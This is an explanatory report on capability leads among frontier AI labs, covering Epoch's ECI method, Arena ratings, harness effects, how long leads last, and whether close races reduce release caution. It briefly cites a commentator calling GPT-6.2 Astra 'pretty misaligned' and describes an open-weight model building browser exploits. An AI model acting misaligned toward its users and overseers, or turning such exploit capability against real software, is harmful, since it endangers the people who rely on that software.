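# Capability leads among top AI labs: how large they are, how long they last, and whether close competition makes releases less careful

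## What is a capability lead, and why might its size matter?

By late November 2026, the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading AI developers, both scored about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of general ability that the research organisation Epoch AI fits to scores from more than 50 tests. Anthropic reached that score first with Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported the model's 174 as a record, up from the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had released its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November 17. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter comparison of the two companies, gives that model's score as 174, and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports that Epoch AI has the two models matching. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2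 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) calls them "the two that top our ECI".

A capability lead is how far one developer's best model outperforms a rival's best. Anthropic led OpenAI by five points for about a week in November, and then the lead disappeared. People who work on AI safety care about the size of a lead because they worry that a developer that sees a rival close behind may test a new model less and release it sooner.

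### The developers

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. In late October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169 on the ECI, GPT-6.1 Sol at 168 and Gemini 4 Argon at 166. Gemini 4 Argon's score was the closest Google had come to the top since February.

The order of the labs behind them depends on the month and the test. Meta makes the Muse models, and xAI, Elon Musk's lab, makes Grok. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm with its own index, ranked Meta third among labs. The main Chinese developers are Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM).

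The top labs used to be further apart. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks ratings from the Arena, a website where people vote between two models' anonymous answers and the votes produce a chess-style rating. In early 2023 OpenAI's best model was rated 1,322 and Google's best was rated 1,117. By March 2026 Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481) were all within 25 points of one another.

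### Frontier models, benchmarks and releases

A frontier model is one at or near the highest measured capability when it is released. Companies also use the phrase more loosely for their top product. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra the company's "new frontier model", and Astra fits both definitions.

Testers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that they give to many models. The tasks might be exam questions or bugs in real software for the model to fix. Any single benchmark eventually stops being able to rank the good models, because they all score near the maximum. Stanford HAI found that the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. This is why researchers combine many benchmarks into one index.

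Like an average, an index hides where a model is strong. When GPT-6 Astra first took the top of the ECI, it scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 (Epoch AI has since revised both scores upward). Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the scores down by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering, so a company that wanted a coding assistant would have picked Fable 5.1.

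The November tie is likewise a fair summary, though any single test may show one model ahead. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. Mowshowitz points out that Fable leads only at its most expensive setting; one setting down, the two models tie at 62. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks, in fields from chip design to quantitative trading, but judged it poor at software engineering.

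A developer can release a model in several steps, which may be weeks or months apart. It can announce the model, open it to selected partners, or sell it through a chat product or an API, the channel by which other companies' software calls the model. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on September 30, 2026 and to the public on October 13. The gap was longer for OpenAI's o3, for which Epoch AI records a publication date of December 20, 2024 and a release date of April 16, 2025. Counting OpenAI's lead from the announcement therefore adds almost four months. Some models never reach the general public. Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on all its paid plans and its API but, according to Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, kept Mythos 5.2, a twin without the same safeguards, for vetted groups.

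The other extreme is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model) anyone can download. Its developer cannot recall it afterwards or monitor how people use it. Most leading American models are closed, but Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes China's developers as a "heavily open-weight ecosystem".

Open weights are one reason the leader's distance from its followers matters for safety, as well as the contest for first place. Even if the leader is careful with a dangerous ability, a follower may soon release the weights of a model with a similar one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), from a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimated that the best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by less than a year. In November 2026 Bogaart and colleagues described an experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model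 from Z.ai, studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

### Where a model's ability comes from

Developers train a model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text. The training program compares each prediction with the actual text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to improve later predictions. The pre-training loss is the average error that remains at the end. Perplexity expresses the same quantity, and Parekh explains it as a measure of how often the right answer surprises the model. For both measures, a lower value means better predictions.

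The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as writing a program or proving a theorem. A checker grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good grades. This stage was central to the "reasoning" models of late 2024, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Bogaart and colleagues note that ECI scores have climbed faster since then.

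A lead can start in either stage. Early in 2026 the second stage seemed more important. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* summarised that year's international report as finding that gains came increasingly from refinement after the initial training. But pre-training has since improved again. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal loss figures in November, and by Parekh's reading of the chart they barely changed from late 2023 through 2025, then fell in 2026 by about five times as much as in the three years before. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes that model to investment in both stages and to work on alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developer intends. Which stage produced a lead may affect how long it lasts, since a rival can copy an idea without first buying a larger computer.

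### Points, months and unreleased models

A lead can be measured in points or in time. Points are easy to read off but hard to interpret, because Epoch AI set the ECI's scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between models are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the evaluator METR, so Anthropic's five-point lead in November was not trivial.

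From GPT-5, in August 2025, to Fable 5.2, the top score rose 24 points in 15 months, or about 1.6 points a month. At that average pace, a five-point gap represents roughly three months of progress. Yet OpenAI closed the gap in about a week. GPT-6.2 Astra must have been close to finished when Fable 5.2 appeared, since OpenAI could not have done three months' work in that week. The time a rival needs to close a gap can therefore differ from the amount of progress the gap represents, because it depends heavily on what the rival has already developed but not released.

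Estimates of how far "behind" a follower is need the same care. On a version of the ECI for cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 of March 2026 (157) and its GPT-5.5 of April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. The gap is 11 points, or six to seven months if measured by how long ago the leading models scored about 160. Z.ai could take more or less time than that to reach 171.

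Small gaps are also statistically uncertain. In November, Epoch AI changed its method so that it could estimate the probability that one model is better than another. Bogaart and colleagues report that, under the new method, GPT-6 Astra had a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, though both had scored 169 in October, and a 99% probability of being more capable than Fable 5.1, which had scored three points lower. A tie in whole points can therefore hide a likely leader, and this may be true of the tie at 174.

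A laboratory can stay in the lead longer than any one of its models. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5, 2026 with a score of 157.9, was the best publicly available model for seven weeks. On April 23 another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5 Pro, displaced it with a score of 161.3, so OpenAI kept first place. Leads therefore look shorter when measured by model than by company, even in the same data.

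All of these figures describe public models, but developers use their finished models internally before releasing them. Parekh puts the pre-training loss of OpenAI's best internal model near 0.73, against about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008. These two facts can't settle who leads in private, because each lab measures loss on its own data and a proof can't be compared with a loss figure. They do show that the public tie is only between released models, and that the people who decide on releases know things about their own lab's position that no leaderboard includes.

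### Why the distance might change behaviour

Release caution is the testing, disclosure, safeguards and access limits that a developer applies before and at release, nearly all of which take time. Some of it is visible in system cards, which developers publish to report a model's safety tests, and in the safety frameworks many developers have, which set out the safeguards that particular capabilities require.

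Suppose a developer has a finished model and plans six more weeks of testing. If the nearest rival is a year behind, the delay costs a little revenue. If the rival may launch an equal model next week, the developer could lose first place, and with it customers, staff and investors. Even a careful company can feel this pressure, because whoever approves the testing has to accept a greater risk of loss for each week of it. Formal race models, in which competitors trade safety for speed to finish first, express this idea mathematically. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's commentary on the international report, describes the same practical choice between getting to market quickly and testing safety thoroughly.

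Close competition could also make companies more careful. BISI describes a second pressure, the damage to a company's reputation if its system causes harm. That pressure plausibly grows when rivals are close, because customers frightened by an accident can quickly switch to an equally good product. Stanford HAI observes that as models become harder to tell apart on capability, competition shifts toward cost and reliability. Careful testing may improve reliability, but competition on price is unlikely to encourage it.

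A wide lead does not guarantee careful releases either. A lab with no close rival may still hurry to earn money from its lead while it lasts, or to widen it. It may take its own success as evidence that its safety work is good enough. It is also the first to face any new dangers that come with a new level of capability, so it can't learn from other labs' mistakes. These are possibilities, and no measurements support them yet.

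The November releases show how hard this is to judge from outside. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week after Anthropic took the lead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded at the launch that the company had more work to do on making the new models nice to work with, and Mowshowitz called Astra "pretty misaligned". This could mean that OpenAI rushed the release to answer a rival, but the same model scored 37.6% on the alignment tasks in GDPx, about four times the previous best, Fable 5.2's 9.3%. The timing is also consistent with OpenAI having set the launch date months earlier.

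## How is the distance between AI labs measured?

Researchers infer a model's general ability from test scores because they can't measure it directly. They must choose which tests to use, how much weight to give each one, and under what conditions the models take them. These choices can change which model leads. In early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI but five points behind it on Artificial Analysis's index.

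### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistical model behind the ECI, which places AI models and benchmarks on one scale. AI models released two years apart have rarely taken the same tests, because the older one would score near zero on a test hard enough for the newer one. But some models released in between have taken both the old and new tests, and the method uses their scores to estimate how much harder the new tests are.

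It resembles item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate pupils' ability and questions' difficulty together. Each model gets one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

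On the paper's raw scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and o3 has 2.51. For an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts scores of 65% for GPT-5 and 51% for o3, a difference any tester would notice. For an easier benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 1, it predicts 99.9% and 99.8%, which are too close to tell the models apart even though the gap in capability is the same.

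To fit the model, Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with three or fewer scores. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts these values until the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores is as small as possible. A small penalty on large values keeps the estimates from becoming extreme.

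This leaves the scale open, because adding the same amount to every C and D doesn't change the predictions, and neither does doubling every slope while halving every C and D. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI then rescales and shifts the values so that its two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, score 130 and 150. Their raw values in the paper are 1.81 and 2.65, so one raw unit equals about 24 ECI points.

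The method's main attraction is that nobody sets the benchmarks' weights by hand, but the choice of benchmarks still matters. For example, if Epoch AI split one benchmark into two similar halves, that benchmark would count almost double, even though no model had answered any new questions.

A bigger assumption is that one number can describe a model. When Ho and colleagues compared their fitted numbers' predictions with the real scores, the predictions accounted for about 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, which is good for such a crude method. The errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's models showed the opposite tendency.

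Google DeepMind, one of the companies the index ranks, funded the paper and employs two of its five authors. This is a potential conflict of interest, but Epoch AI publishes the code and holds full rights over the index.

### Arena ratings, Artificial Analysis and METR

The Arena calculates chess-style ratings from people's votes on which model's answer they prefer, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often each model will win. If d is the difference in points, the higher-rated model's expected win rate is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a tie counted as half a win. A 39-point lead gives 1 / (1 + 0.80), or about 56%, which leaves the lower-rated model with about 44%.

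By the same formula, OpenAI's 205-point lead over Google in early 2023 meant winning about 76% of votes between the two. The 22 points between the highest and lowest of the top four labs in March 2026 meant winning about 53%. Votes also depend on taste, since a clear layout or a friendly tone can decide between two equally correct answers, and most voters can't check a difficult proof. Epoch AI leaves chess-style ratings out of the ECI because the ECI's formula needs scores between 0 and 1, so the two measures are largely independent.

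Artificial Analysis uses a simpler measure, its Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of test scores. Version 4.3, from September 2026, gave 30% of the weight to agents (models carrying out long tasks with tools), 20% to coding, 30% to general tests and 20% to scientific reasoning. The current methodology has four categories weighted at 25% each. The company also runs a Coding Agent Index, which tests a model inside a coding product such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code.

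Anyone can see what went into an average, but it counts an extra point on an easy test as much as an extra point on a very hard one if the two tests have the same weight. The index also runs from 0 to 100, so a point does not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale, and a five-point lead on it is not comparable with a five-point lead on the ECI.

METR instead measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI reproduces figures of about five minutes for GPT-4, 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Time horizons are easier to picture than index points, but they can be very imprecise. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to more than 20.

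Models with higher ECI scores usually have longer time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that a model's horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is again the raw capability. The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, close to METR's figure. But models with nearly equal ECI scores can have different horizons. Opus 4.5 scores 149.6 and GPT-5 scores 150.0, yet METR's central estimate of the horizon is twice as long for Opus 4.5 as for GPT-5.

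### Turning points into months

Dividing a gap in points by the number of points the best score gains each year gives the gap in years. To estimate that rate, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the highest ECI score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet on April 8, 2024. The top score rose by about 8 points a year before that date and by about 15 points a year after it (90% confidence interval 13 to 18).

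Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, for example, was released on April 20 and scores 151.41 in Epoch AI's table from July 2026. The best public model on that day, GPT-5.4 Pro, scores 157.91. Dividing the 6.5-point difference by 15 points per year gives a gap of 0.43 years, or about 5.2 months.

The backward-looking gap is the time since the leaders first reached the follower's present score. It is calculated from release dates, without an assumed rate. The first model to score above Kimi K2.6's 151.41 was Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.43. Google released it on November 18, 2025, 153 days (about five months) before Kimi K2.6. The two methods give similar results here.

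The agreement is partly luck. Gemini 3 Pro scored two points above Kimi K2.6, while the previous record holder, GPT-5 Pro, released on October 7, scored 150.48, slightly below it. In the newsletter article *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) prefers to compare smooth trend lines fitted to each side's scores, because new models arrive in steps and rarely have exactly the same score. The article also reports a range based on the models scoring just below and just above. Another option is to draw a straight line between those two models and find the date when it crosses Kimi K2.6's score of 151.41. The table applies the simpler variants to Kimi K2.6.

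| Method | Gap on April 20, 2026 |
|---|---|
| 6.5 points at 15 points a year | 5.2 months |
| 6.5 points at 13 to 18 points a year | 4.3 to 6.0 months |
| Back to Gemini 3 Pro, just above | 153 days (5.0 months) |
| Back to GPT-5 Pro, just below | 195 days (6.4 months) |
| Back to a line drawn between the two | 182 days (6.0 months) |

Four to six and a half months would be a fair summary of the gap, but this range depends on the period used to calculate the rate of progress. At the faster pace since GPT-5, about 1.6 points a month, a gap of 6.5 points equals about four months.

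The two kinds of gap also respond differently to new releases. On April 23, three days after Kimi K2.6 appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.29. Kimi K2.6's deficit jumped to 9.9 points, or nearly eight months at 15 points a year, and its backward-looking gap grew by three days. Both figures are correct, but the deficit in points counts a new advance immediately, while the backward-looking gap measures only how long ago the leaders passed the follower's level.

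### Looking forward

A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present score. For a distance of Δ points, it is roughly Δ divided by the follower's future rate of improvement, while the backward-looking gap is roughly Δ divided by the leaders' past rate. The two gaps are equal only if these rates are the same.

scaling01 estimated that Moonshot's models were improving by 13.8 points a year in mid-2026. At that rate, Moonshot would need 5.7 months from Kimi K2.6's release to reach a score of 157.91. Its next flagship, Kimi K3, arrived after 87 days with a provisional score of 155.5, which was faster progress than scaling01 had estimated but still 2.4 points short.

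The gaps can differ much more than this. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations. scaling01 puts its ECI score at about 161 and uses fitted trend lines to estimate when Chinese models will reach that score. The backward-looking gap for Kimi K3 is 6.1 months, but the trend line for the best Chinese models doesn't reach 161 until March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview. The 90% confidence band runs from about nine to 14 months. Part of the difference arises because scaling01 counts from the leader's release. The wait is under eight months if counted from Kimi K3's announcement in July.

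Such a forecast assumes that the follower's trend continues. It will be wrong if the follower runs short of computing power, or if it discovers or copies a better method. It will also be wrong if the follower has a stronger model nearly ready, as OpenAI did in November 2026.

### Uncertain scores and changing scores

The gap between Kimi K2.6 and the leader, GPT-5.4 Pro, looks less certain when confidence intervals are considered. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 an interval of 148.62 to 158.04 and GPT-5.4 Pro an interval of 155.37 to 165.49, an overlap of nearly three points. Kimi K2.6 would match the leader's central score at the top of its interval, but at the bottom it would fall below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released more than eight months earlier.

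This somewhat exaggerates the doubt. The errors in different models' scores are probably linked, because the scores come from the same fit. If Epoch AI has misjudged how hard a difficult benchmark is, the scores of all the strong models shift together, and the distances between them change less. This would explain how Epoch AI could be 99% sure in November that GPT-6 Astra was better than Fable 5.1, which scored only three points lower. Overlapping intervals are a reason to be cautious about a lead, but they don't show that there is no lead.

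Scores are less certain for models with few results. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, scores 144.24, but its interval runs from 140.46 to 159.83, which is from well below o3's score to above GPT-5.4 Pro's.

Scores can also change after they are published, because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together. Each new result can slightly shift old scores, even for models nobody has tested again. In an earlier fit, which Epoch AI used for its analysis of the 2024 acceleration, Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.03. In the July 2026 table, they scored 153.43 and 153.75. Google's two-point lead had become a slight lead for OpenAI, although neither model had changed. Such reversals can also change the number of days a model is counted as leading. Epoch AI says they are rare and large shifts are rarer, but a lead of a point or less can easily vanish in the next update.

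Artificial Analysis's scores also change when its grading or tests change. In August 2026, it upgraded the AI models that grade some of the answers, and scores rose slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Changes to the tests have larger effects. GPT-6 Astra had 61 points on its launch day and 53 six days later, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* later listed it at 57. A chart that combined these scores would make the model appear to get worse and then recover. Scores on this index are comparable only within one version.

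One reason for the changes is that benchmarks saturate, meaning that top models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Epoch AI estimates that this usually happens within one to three years, and for some benchmarks within months. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out, came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it, 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. A slightly better rival could not have shown its lead on any of the three.

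Combining many benchmarks helps if enough of them are still hard. But most models score near zero on the newest tests, at the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates how difficult these tests are. The evidence is thinnest at the top of the scale, where the leading models are.

### Training towards the tests, and GPT-6 Astra

Developers can also train a model towards the tests used to judge it, which need not involve cheating. If a popular benchmark consists of short coding tasks, practice on similar tasks will raise the model's score more than its general ability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the ECI understates the distance between open and closed models.

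Some indices are more exposed to the problem than others. On one index, from Artificial Analysis, scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind the American leaders, compared with about five months on the ECI. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index, and scaling01 thinks these are easy targets for reinforcement learning. Training towards tests may not explain the whole difference, since Moonshot's models could really be better at that kind of work than at mathematics, where Kimi K3 did poorly.

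GPT-6 Astra at first looked like another case of training towards tests. OpenAI released it on September 3, 2026, and reported near-perfect scores on the tests it chose to advertise. The same day, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Astra's score on Artificial Analysis's index. It had 61 points, the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which put it behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and five points behind Fable 5.1. Training towards tests would be expected to produce this pattern of high scores on the developer's chosen tests and weaker results on an outsider's index.

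Artificial Analysis then changed the index. By September 9, Astra and Fable 5.1 were tied at 53 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Muse Spark 1.3 was now five points behind them and GPT-5.6 Sol six. Version 4.3 had replaced Terminal-Bench, in which a model works through a computer's command line, with a harder edition, and a banking test with AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows. Astra came first on both new tests. They carry only 15% of the weight, too little to account for the 13 points that Fable 5.1 lost, so the changes in the preceding version probably contributed.

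The revision is evidence against the suspicion that Astra owed its scores to practice on public tests. All 657 tasks in AutomationBench-AA are private, so OpenAI could not have trained on them, and a model that depended on such practice should have done worse there. Version 4.3 as a whole gives 45% of its weight to tests with private questions or answers, up from 40% in the previous version, and Astra gained on Fable 5.1.

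A better explanation is that the two models are good at different things, and the indices weight those things differently. Fable 5.1 is ahead on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Astra's greatest strength on the ECI was mathematics, and version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's index has no test devoted to mathematics. Neither Astra's two-point lead on the ECI nor its five-point deficit on the other index was a mistake, but anyone who saw only one of them in the first week of September would have misjudged how secure the lead was.

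None of these indices counts cost in the score, so a lab that matches its rival at less than half the cost appears only level with it. Astra scored 53 points at an average cost of $3.26 a task, while Fable 5.1 tied it at $7.63.

### The same model with two scores

A model always takes a test through software called a harness, which determines what tools the model can use, what it remembers from one step to the next and what happens when a conversation grows too long. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, shows how much the harness can affect results. ARC Prize tried Astra with two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, adapted to OpenAI's system, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations.

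Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. The adapted run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that with reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapted harness, 34 percentage points more than at maximum effort in the standard one.

On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, a lead of 55 points. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored on a different harness, which made the lead look like 92 points.

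The pattern appeared again in November with GPT-6.2 Astra. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted setup, but Mowshowitz quotes a score of 70.3% from ARC Prize for the standard one. Between September and November, OpenAI's models gained nearly eight points on the standard setup but almost nothing on the adapted one, where the September score was already close to 100%.

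OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which kind of score is right. According to The Decoder, OpenAI holds that a benchmark always measures the setup along with the model, while ARC Prize holds that only a common setup makes comparisons fair. Both have a point. Someone who uses the model through OpenAI's own software gets something closer to the adapted result. A comparison between labs needs equal conditions, but a common setup can be unequal if it discards information that one company's models rely on more than another's.

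The ECI has this problem too. Epoch AI uses consistent setups for the tests it runs itself, but many of the scores come from other sources, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that those generally involve different harnesses for different models. When two labs are a point or two apart, some of the gap may come from the software around the models.

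## How long does the leading lab stay ahead?

A model that takes first place on the ECI usually keeps it for about seven weeks. A lab can stay first for much longer, because the next top model often comes from the same lab. OpenAI led for about 81% of the time between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and November 9, 2026. Three of its later leads lasted roughly six to seven months each, while no rival has yet held first place for three months straight.

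### Individual models

The seven-week figure comes from a July 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. Epoch AI ordered the models in its index by release date and picked out each one that scored higher than every earlier model. A model's time at the top is the number of days from its release to the release of the next such model. The analysis starts with GPT-4, released on March 14, 2023, because earlier models have too few test scores for reliable estimates.

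GPT-4 stayed in first place for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on February 29, 2024. That is about 3.6 times as long as the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1.

| Model | Developer | Reached first place | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 14, 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 17, 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 20, 2024 | 84 |
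| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 7, 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 10, 2025 | 58 |

Epoch AI counts 17 models that took the lead after GPT-4, through June 2026, and held it for a median of about seven weeks. By its scores, only 16 models led for at least a day. The seventeenth may be Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex but which scored 0.3 points lower. GPT-5.5 Pro, the last model in the count, still led when the data ended.

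Most of the drop in these figures, from a year to seven weeks, came at once, when GPT-4 lost first place. The six models that took the lead in 2024 kept it for 65 days on average, and the seven that took it in 2025 kept it for 45. It is harder to say whether GPT-4's year in the lead was unusual, because the public index has no scores for models released before 2023. Epoch AI's provisional estimates suggest that long leads before then are unlikely.

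The early part of the record was also reconstructed afterward. GPT-5 is one of the scale's two anchors, so nobody could have consulted this index before August 2025. When OpenAI's staff decided how long to test a model in 2023 or 2024, they judged their lead from other evidence and may have thought it was larger or smaller than it now appears.

### Laboratories

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times" since Claude 3 Opus. That figure counts changes in the leading model, and in eight of the 16 changes visible in the scores, OpenAI replaced its own model. For example, o1-mini and o1 are listed separately in the table above, but together they kept OpenAI in first place for 194 days, from September 12, 2024, to March 25, 2025.

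Another OpenAI run began on April 16, 2025, when OpenAI released o3, although the same table suggests a later start, with o3-pro in June. The run lasted 216 days, through o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18. It was the longest run since GPT-4. OpenAI regained the lead on December 11 with GPT-5.2 Pro and probably kept it until June 9, 2026, with GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro.

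The next table gives the full sequence. Each margin is the new leader's advantage over the model it displaced. The margins up to June 2026 come from the scores Epoch AI used in a September 2026 analysis of the pace of progress, and the last two were reported at the time.

| Laboratory | First model of the run | Took first place | Days in first place | Margin in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | 352 | – |
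| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 29, 2024 | 40 | 0.3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | April 9, 2024 | 72 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20, 2024 | 84 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | September 12, 2024 | 194 | 6.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | 22 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 16, 2025 | 216 | 2.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 23 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 180 | 2.0 |
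| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | 86 | 0.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | 67 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | about 8, then a tie | 5 |

As of November 9, 2026, OpenAI had led for a total of 1,081 days, Anthropic for 210 and Google for 45. No model from Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer has been first. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI usually led for a long stretch, lost the lead to a rival for a few weeks or months, and then regained it.

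The choice of dates affects some of these runs. If o3 was already as good when OpenAI announced it in December 2024 as when it was released, Google's 22-day lead in the spring of 2025 was only over released models. Counting o3 from its announcement, OpenAI led without a break for 432 days, from September 2024 to November 2025. The date used for Gemini 2.5 Pro matters less. Google first released it as an experimental version on March 25, but Epoch AI's September data use March 31, the date of a later preview, which would shorten Google's lead to 16 days.

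Several of OpenAI's leading models were also Pro models, which are enhanced versions of its standard ones. Excluding them doesn't change the dates when first place passed between labs, but it does change the margins. OpenAI's lead over Google in December 2025 shrinks from 2.0 points to less than 0.3, and Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in June 2026 grows from 0.8 points to 3.8. OpenAI's lead in the first half of 2026 was therefore more secure for customers who could use the Pro models than for those who compared the standard ones.

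### Who led in the summer of 2026?

Some of the lead changes dated in the table depend on score differences so small that either model could have come out ahead. The clearest case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. According to the news site ProPakistani, Epoch AI's first scores put it one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. In the July study, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 161.29 to 161.00, so Fable 5 does not appear among the leaders. In the September scores, Fable 5 led again, by 162.48 to 161.71.

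The length of OpenAI's lead therefore depends on the version of the data. In the June and September versions, the lead ended after 180 days. In the July version, it was still going and would have lasted until Anthropic released a stronger model, Fable 5.1, in late summer. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro differ by less than one point, and their 90% confidence intervals are each about six points wide, so the difference is too small to establish which model is stronger.

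Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 soon after its launch because of a US government directive. Epoch AI's method counts all the days from one release to the next, including those when customers couldn't use the leading model.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came out in July without changing the order. In the September scores, they had 161.06 and 161.59, which left four models from two labs within a point and a half of one another. The Decoder reported a similar result from Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, where Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place with 67 points. Calling the summer of 2026 a tie would be fairer than calling it an 86-day Anthropic lead.

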